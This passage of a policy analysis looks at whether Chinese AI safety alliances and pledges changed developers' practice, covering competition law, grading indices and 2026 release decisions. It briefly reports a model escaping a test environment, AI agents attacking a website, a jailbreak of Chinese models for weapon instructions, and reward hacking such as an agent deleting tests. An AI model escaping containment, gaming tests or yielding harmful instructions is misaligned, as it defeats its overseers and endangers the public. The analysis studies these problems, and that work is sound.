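| Exchange details of an attack and its repair | Low, if they leave out prices, customers and launch dates |
| Adopt a common safety test | Low, unless the test serves to keep competitors out |
| Pause a release under a threshold that each company sets for itself | Low, because each company decides alone |
| Agree that nobody will release a certain kind of model before a set date | High, because they may be limiting sales or new products |
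| Agree not to deal with a company that fails a test | High, because this could be a joint boycott |

A joint delay could therefore breach the law. Suppose five developers learn that their next models can carry out serious cyberattacks and agree to delay release for three months. Article 20 could exempt them, but they would have to prove that the agreement had a permitted purpose, did not severely restrict competition and let consumers share the benefits. The permitted purposes include better technology, common standards and public interests such as environmental protection and disaster relief. Preventing cyberattacks could plausibly count as a public interest, though the article does not mention AI safety. If the five companies held most of the market, they would find it harder to prove that the delay did not severely restrict competition.

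Companies that agree to delay a release would have a better case if the delay concerned a specific flaw and each company could release its model as soon as it had repaired the flaw. Sharing the technical warning and letting each company decide whether to wait would carry even less legal risk. A company that carries out a forbidden agreement can be fined between 1 and 10 percent of its previous year's sales, and an association can be fined up to 3 million yuan.

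AIIA may not legally be a trade association. The guidelines define one as a registered organisation of businesses and individuals from the same industry, but AIIA's members also include universities and government bodies. Its member companies would be competitors under Article 17 either way. CAICT's approval probably would not protect them, because CAICT is a research institute and cannot grant exemptions. A regulator with the necessary legal power could order all developers to delay a dangerous type of model, and they would be obeying a rule rather than making an agreement.

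No Chinese developer appears to have publicly cited competition law as a reason for withholding safety information. The law would be a much stronger reason to refuse a joint pause than to refuse to warn a rival about an attack.

### Does a state convener help?

The case for a government-backed secretariat is that it can bring rivals together when none of them trusts another to run the exchange. In the model, it can increase w, because companies expect to deal with the ministry's institute for many years. It can also add a reward for sharing or a penalty for withholding. Some of CAICT's achievements support this view, including the 22 signatures on the pledge and a benchmark it has kept running.

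The opposing view is that companies formally do what the secretariat asks but tell it little in confidence. Such a company would sign a pledge, since signing requires little and is easy for the government to see. It would then submit a general account of its safety work and keep quiet about its failures. Graylin and colleagues' finding that leading developers treat safety as compliance is consistent with this view, as are the generic entries on CAICT's disclosure website.

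The state also has its own interests. According to Luong and Arnold, AIIA once argued that authoritative third parties such as itself, rather than private companies, should lead the standardisation of AI chips. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and Graylin and colleagues report that central and local governments want shares in start-ups. A private developer might wonder whether an institute under a ministry would treat its secrets the same way as those of a company in which the state has invested. There is no public evidence that CAICT has passed one company's information to another, but a company could still decide not to send anything because of the risk.

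The evidence supports the first view on bringing companies together and the second on what they then reveal. It does not prove that state involvement causes their silence, because developers would also hide valuable methods from a purely private exchange. A better test would be to have the same Chinese companies report similar flaws to both CAICT and an independent body. Fear of the state would be the likely reason if they gave the independent body much more detail, but competition would be a better explanation if both received the same bland reports.

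### Making it cheaper to share

Anonymity reduces k, but an anonymous report can sometimes be traced to its source. A limited promise of leniency would help more. Under Chinese competition law, a company that reports a cartel it belongs to and provides important evidence may already receive a reduced penalty or none. AI regulators could offer similar treatment to a developer that promptly reports and repairs a flaw, with exceptions for deliberate violations and for companies that knowingly left users in danger.

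Alliances can also pool the cost of testing. Suppose a set of cyberattack tests costs 12 million yuan to build. If twelve developers shared one set equally, each would pay 1 million instead of 12 million. Larger companies could also contribute more, or lend chips to smaller ones for the tests. Each company should still run some tests of its own, because a mistake in the shared set would affect all twelve.

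Buyers could use procurement to reward companies for contributing. Some Chinese local governments have already tied subsidies to alliance membership, and several state-owned companies that buy AI systems belong to AIIA. These buyers could give extra points to a supplier that publishes dated results for the exact AI model it is selling, including the failures it found and how it fixed them. If the extra sales were worth 3 per round in the model, the threshold for the costly information would fall from 0.9 to 0.6.

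If buyers awarded points for reporting few flaws, they would encourage companies to search less carefully, while points for longer reports would produce more generic text. A buyer could instead have an independent tester repeat a few of the published tests. Government buyers should also award points for disclosure rather than alliance membership, so that a small developer with good evidence does not lose a contract because it never joined AIIA. The Anti-Monopoly Law requires public bodies to check whether their rules on business activity harm fair competition.

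## Judging whether the alliances have changed company practice

Chinese developers have taken many safety measures since seventeen of them signed AIIA's pledge in December 2024. They would have taken some of these anyway, because the law required them, customers wanted them or foreign competitors already had them. To credit an alliance with a change, one has to estimate what the companies would have done without it. Nobody can observe that directly, but four questions about each measure help:

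- Did the company begin after it signed?
- Did companies that never signed do the same?
- Did the law already require it?
- Has anyone outside the company verified it?

### How to use the four questions

Suppose a company that signed a safety pledge says it red-teams every model before release. If it already did so in 2023, the pledge only described existing practice. If it started in 2025, the pledge may have been the reason, but much else had changed by then, including the models' abilities.

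Companies that did not sign give some idea of how much would have changed anyway. Suppose that the share of signatories publishing red-team results rose from 30 to 60 percent after the pledge, while the share of other developers doing so rose from 20 to 45 percent (all invented figures). The estimated effect of the pledge is then

(60 − 30) − (45 − 20) = 5 percentage points,

and not 30. Statisticians call this method difference in differences. It assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the pledge. If the companies that signed were the ones already planning to improve, the estimate is too high. If the others copied the signatories, perhaps through a shared standard, it is too low.

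China has too few leading developers for such percentages to mean much. AIIA's list had 22 signatories in July 2025, and the only prominent model developers missing were Moonshot, StepFun, Xiaomi and Meituan. With four companies in the comparison group, one company changing its policy would move the group's rate by 25 percentage points. Examining individual measures closely makes more sense.

Officials may discuss a rule with developers months before publishing it, and a developer may change its product early to avoid trouble later. The question of whether the law explains a change in company practice therefore has to cover rules that companies could anticipate.

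A safety measure that no outsider has verified may not be in use. Verification does not show why the company adopted the measure, however. The best evidence that a pledge was the cause would be a document, such as the minutes of a board meeting at which directors approved a new test because of the pledge.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues tried something similar with voluntary commitments to the White House. Fifteen companies made eight commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses outside red-teamers, and searched for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. A company could score zero on an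 indicator either because it had not adopted the practice or because it had not disclosed it publicly.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Eleven of the sixteen companies got no points for protecting their model weights.

All sixteen companies got a point for joining a forum that shares information, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the American AI safety institute. Only seven got the point for a forum that shares information about risks, and only two got the point for sharing non-public information with the government. Judging Chinese developers by their membership of AIIA would likewise give them credit just for joining.

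Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74 percent on average, compared with 41 percent for the other companies. The Forum may have helped, since it has published guidance on carrying out voluntary commitments. But its members, which by then also included Meta and Amazon, had more money and more at stake than most of the others. Early signatories also scored higher than later ones, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The same may be true of the companies that signed AIIA's pledge first.

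The scores measure how well companies complied by a certain date, not whether the commitments changed their behaviour. Every company reported what its models could do, for example, but companies that want customers would do that without a pledge. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that signatories report, perhaps after six months, what they did for each commitment and whether they did it because of the commitment. The White House had set up no way to monitor the companies. AIIA did better because CAICT asked its signatories for an account within three months, though it published only their combined answers.

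### What the alliance can take credit for

The clearest effect of the pledge is that eighteen signatories answered CAICT's request for information, though no law obliged them to. Companies outside the pledge had nothing to report on. But the published answers are generic, and nobody outside the programme appears to have checked them. The answers show that the pledge got companies to describe their safety work, which is a smaller achievement than getting them to do more of it.

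The evidence that the alliance led to most of the other measures is weaker. Signatories filter prohibited content and label synthetic media, but Chinese law required both before December 2024. Many probably red-team their models, as they promised, but few publish results with dates, so outsiders cannot tell which companies started testing because of the pledge.

CAICT's own tests also give little sign of a large effect. ChinAI reported that in July 2025 CAICT rated most of the coding models it tested as medium or high risk. All three developers had signed the pledge seven months earlier, and signing had clearly not been enough to make their models hard to misuse. But CAICT had not published a comparable coding test from before the pledge, so the models may have been safer than earlier ones.

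### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has graded three Chinese developers more than once. Its summer 2026 edition covers nine companies, including Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (Zhipu). The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F.

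| | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, December 2025 | D | D- | D |
| Overall, summer 2026 | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- |

For risk assessment, the experts looked at whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities and lets outsiders test its models before release. Current harms covers benchmark scores, privacy, safety incidents and military use. Existential safety covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. Governance includes whistleblower protection.

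No company got higher than a C+. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral failed, as did DeepSeek. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored slightly higher than xAI and Mistral.

All three Chinese companies had signed AIIA's pledge eighteen months before this edition, but each got an F for risk assessment, the area closest to the pledge's promise of red-teaming. The grades don't prove that the companies broke the promise, because the pledge lets them keep their results private and the experts could only grade what they saw.

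The experts gave the companies a little credit for signing safety commitments, although one expert called the commitments "generic and used only as a reference". Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also gained slightly from having dedicated safety teams. But the institute writes that the ratings of all three companies largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own safety leadership.

The drop in scores between December and the summer is weaker evidence of decline than it looks, because the institute added two indicators, on major incidents and on military use, and one new expert joined the panel. The experts may also expect more from companies as models become more capable. Small gaps between companies' scores are even less meaningful. If four experts graded an area and one gave a D instead of an F, the company's score would rise by 0.25 in that area and by 0.04 overall, which is four times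 the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire and the other two did not, so the experts knew more about Z.ai. CnAISDA lent its name to the revised pledge, and one of the seven experts, Zeng Yi, is among the leaders listed on its website, according to AI Frontiers. The institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest, and one grader among several could not have moved the averages far.

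A more basic limit is that the index leaves out Moonshot and every other Chinese developer that had not signed, so nobody can use it to compare signatories with non-signatories. Its evidence also ends before the companies' most interesting steps of 2026.

### Concordia AI's risk monitoring

The grades mostly cover what companies publish. Concordia AI also evaluates frontier models itself, through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that the results for the first quarter of 2026 showed safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July 2026. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

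Risk can rise even while safeguards improve. For example, if a model can do 10 percent of a set of dangerous tasks and refuses half of those, an attacker succeeds with 5 percent. If its successor can do 60 percent and refuses 70 percent of those, the attacker succeeds with 18 percent, more than three times as many. (This example is invented and does not use Concordia AI's formula.) A new version of a platform may also use different tests, which could account for part of a rise in measured risk.

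The split between misuse and loss of control matches the pledge's shift towards misuse in July 2025, but this could easily be a coincidence. Chinese developers have far more practice with refusals than with tests for loss of control, which could also explain the split.

Concordia AI also presents these as trends in frontier AI generally, not as a comparison between AIIA's signatories and other companies. Its platform would be a good place to make that comparison, by running the same tests on models that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu released before and after December 2024, and on models from Moonshot and StepFun.

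### The missing safety frameworks

The Seoul commitments provide a simpler test because they required their three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. AI Frontiers wrote in autumn 2025 that none of the three had fulfilled the commitments.

The Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu still had no published framework in the summer of 2026, about sixteen months after the deadline. The institute did not grade MiniMax or 01.AI, so AI Frontiers' judgement from autumn 2025 remains the best evidence on them. Both had signed only days before the Paris summit, which would excuse a short delay, but more than half a year had passed by the time of that judgement.

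Other companies have published safety frameworks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve that published or updated one in 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have one. Mistral promised one in Seoul but has none, so the problem is not limited to Chinese companies. Alibaba and DeepSeek also have none, but they never promised one.

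The Seoul commitments may have influenced even the Western frameworks less than it appears. The institute notes that the companies published and updated these frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development unilaterally.

### The steps companies took in 2026

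From August 2026, several Chinese developers took steps that went well beyond content safety. Z.ai, one of the first, delayed the only irreversible part of releasing its new model, GLM-5.3, which was publishing the weights. Diario TI's *Z.ai presenta GLM-5.3 y aplaza sus pesos por una revisión de seguridad* (2026) reports that the company opened the model to subscribers of its coding service on 14 August but held back the weights for about two weeks of cybersecurity tests.

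The model's test results explain the caution. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 percent for the previous model. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On a similar test, ExploitGym, the number of tasks completed within two hours rose from 29 to 105. These are the company's own figures. The model is given known flaws in these tests, so a high score does not mean that it could carry out a whole attack alone.

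Z.ai released the weights about two weeks later, as planned. Before the release, it also warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The licence requires some large companies that offer the model as a service to pass a security review by Z.ai (ilsoftware.it, *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI*, 2026). This gives Z.ai some control over commercial hosts but none over a hacker who ignores the licence. Z.ai does not appear to have said what test result would have made it keep the weights private, information that a safety framework would have made public in advance.

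The staged release fits the pledge's promises on red-teaming and open-source models, but none of these accounts mentions AIIA or the pledge. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai worked with Chinese security teams to search for flaws in open-source software, a form of cooperation outside the alliances.

The prospect of export restrictions, rather than the alliances, could well explain Z.ai's conduct. RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that by 7 July officials were meeting AI companies to discuss export limits or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. RANE describes Z.ai's previous model as almost as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos. Z.ai therefore had an obvious reason, five weeks after 7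 July, to show that it could handle a release responsibly.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. The company had removed data related to cyberattacks from the model's training data but preserved its general programming skills, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while a similar version without these precautions scored 90.5 percent. If the score is the share of tasks completed, the precautions doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the model could still do about four tasks in five. It also outperformed its predecessor. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending the "absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, which is a more modest goal than making the model harmless.

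No outsider had verified the figures. Once the weights are public, anyone can measure the model's capabilities, but only Moonshot has the unfiltered version needed to measure how much the filtering helped.

Moonshot is especially useful for judging the pledge because there is no public sign that it has signed. A company apparently outside the pledge therefore took one of the most specific safety measures of the year. Tencent and Alibaba, which had both signed, moved in the same direction. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model private. (Alibaba may also have wanted the higher revenue of a closed model.)

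When signatories and a non-signatory do similar things within a few months, they are probably responding to something they have in common, most likely government pressure. The commerce ministry published a draft ban on exporting certain AI tools for cyberattacks about a week before Moonshot's announcement. That was too late to affect the training data of such a large model, but officials had been talking to companies since at least early July. Recent incidents may also have influenced them. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, and Moonshot's own Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

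ByteDance's new safety department is a different kind of step, because it changes how the company works on every later model. In October its research unit, Seed, set up the department, called Model-Alignment & Preparedness, to work on the safety of agents and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* reports that its head, Yan Lin, answers directly to the head of Seed, and that the existing Responsible AI team and some of the staff who work on chat models will move into it. ByteDance reportedly formed a separate data and safety department in August, which TechNode says is headed by Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive.

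Seed plans to hire ten researchers at first, in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, according to IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*. According to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*, Seed also promised them computing power and research resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams. Because chips are scarce in China, the computing power is the most expensive part of that promise, and outsiders cannot check whether Seed provides it. Seed also wants to work with independent testers, whose published results would be much better evidence of a change in practice than the size of the team.

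The Paper, a state-backed news outlet, called Seed the first frontier laboratory in China to set up a separate safety and alignment department. If that is right, no other frontier laboratory in China had done so in the 22 months after seventeen companies pledged to create specialised safety teams. Lianhe Zaobao reports that most Chinese model developers had placed this work inside their general compliance systems. The Paper's claim depends on what counts as a separate department, since the Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba with a safety team for its Qwen models.

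ByteDance's only tie to AIIA's pledge is that its cloud subsidiary, Volcano Engine, signed it. No account of ByteDance's new AI safety department mentions the alliance, and the accounts give commercial and technical reasons for creating the department. Seed's staff believe that safety will determine whether companies can use models at scale, and UDN's *字節跳動成立AI安全部門 防AI代理失控* cites cyberattacks by escaped agents as background.

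In October 2026, Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's efforts to reduce reward hacking in agents. Reward hacking occurs when a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. For example, a coding agent rewarded when its program passes a set of tests might delete the tests. The work is relevant to loss of control because an agent that learns to cheat in training may also cheat when people rely on it. But DeepSeek would have a reason to do it even without any interest in safety, since customers do not want an agent that deletes their tests. Neither version of AIIA's pledge mentions reward hacking, and nothing public connects the work to an alliance.

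The table applies the four questions to these steps and to the 2025 disclosures.

| Measure | After signing? | Also outside the pledge? | Did the law require it? | Verified by outsiders? | Public link to an alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosures to CAICT | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, CAICT asked for them |
| Staged release of GLM-5.3 | Yes | Moonshot took a comparable step | No, but officials were discussing controls | The delay, but not the tests | None |
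| Cyber limits in Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot was not a signatory in July 2025 | Yes | No, but a ban was in draft | No | None |
| Seed's safety department | Yes, if Volcano Engine's signature counts | No other case known | No, though ethics committees are compulsory | Not yet | None |
| DeepSeek's work on reward hacking | Unclear | Unclear | No | Unclear | None |

The alliance could have influenced these companies despite the lack of a public link. For example, an engineer may have heard of a good practice at an AIIA meeting and persuaded colleagues to adopt it without anyone recording where the idea came from. Still, a company could easily credit an alliance run by the ministry's own institute, and doing so might please officials. None of these companies seems to have done so, which is modest evidence that the alliance was not the main reason for their practices.

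### Early institution-building or mostly talk

People who study this record disagree about its significance. In their study of CnAISDA, Singer and colleagues regard the network's launch as a pivotal moment for frontier AI governance in China. They argue that the network gives a formal platform to experts with strong government and international connections, and that building it from existing institutes spared the government from choosing among rivals. In AI Frontiers, the same researchers call the network "potentially a kernel of important things to come". They point out that the Shanghai AI Laboratory now studies many of the same risks as British and American testers and has even used the British institute's software. They think good practice can spread through local institutions before countries agree on global rules.

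They acknowledge that CnAISDA has done little of substance about global risks, that safety comes second to economic growth in Chinese policy, and that Chinese work on safety is much less mature than American work.

Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* is more sceptical, and judges China by how its models behave. Researchers at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, got DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to explain how to make drugs, explosives and anthrax. They used a simple trick that people had tried on ChatGPT three years earlier and OpenAI had long since blocked. It worked on DeepSeek's own website, even though the company says a risk control system protects its service. OpenAI closed the researchers' accounts after a single such request. Lingua Sinica concludes that China's official enthusiasm for regulating AI has not made its models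 safe.

In a related criticism of the companies, the Future of Life Institute's experts describe leaving the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

Lingua Sinica's evidence is more direct than an account of new institutions, but it is informal. The researchers don't report how many attempts they made or how many failed. They compare the five minutes they needed with the seven hours that Britain's institute needed for some models, although the two groups may have had different goals. But both companies had promised to red-team their models before release, so either their testers missed an old, well-known trick or the companies knew about it and released the models anyway.

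Supporters of the more hopeful reading can explain any poor result by saying that the institutions are young. Singer and colleagues partly avoid this problem by writing in AI Frontiers that a key indicator would be whether Chinese developers comply with their commitments. By that measure, Zhipu's missing framework counts against the hopeful reading. The steps taken in 2026 show that some Chinese companies are changing, which is hard to explain if the commitments are "mostly talk", but they do not show that the alliances caused the change.

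AIIA could collect better evidence with little extra work. The next time CAICT asks signatories about their practices, it could also ask when and why they began each one, then publish how many named the pledge, a regulation, a customer or an incident. Signatories might credit the pledge to please the organiser, so it would help to ask developers that never signed the same questions.
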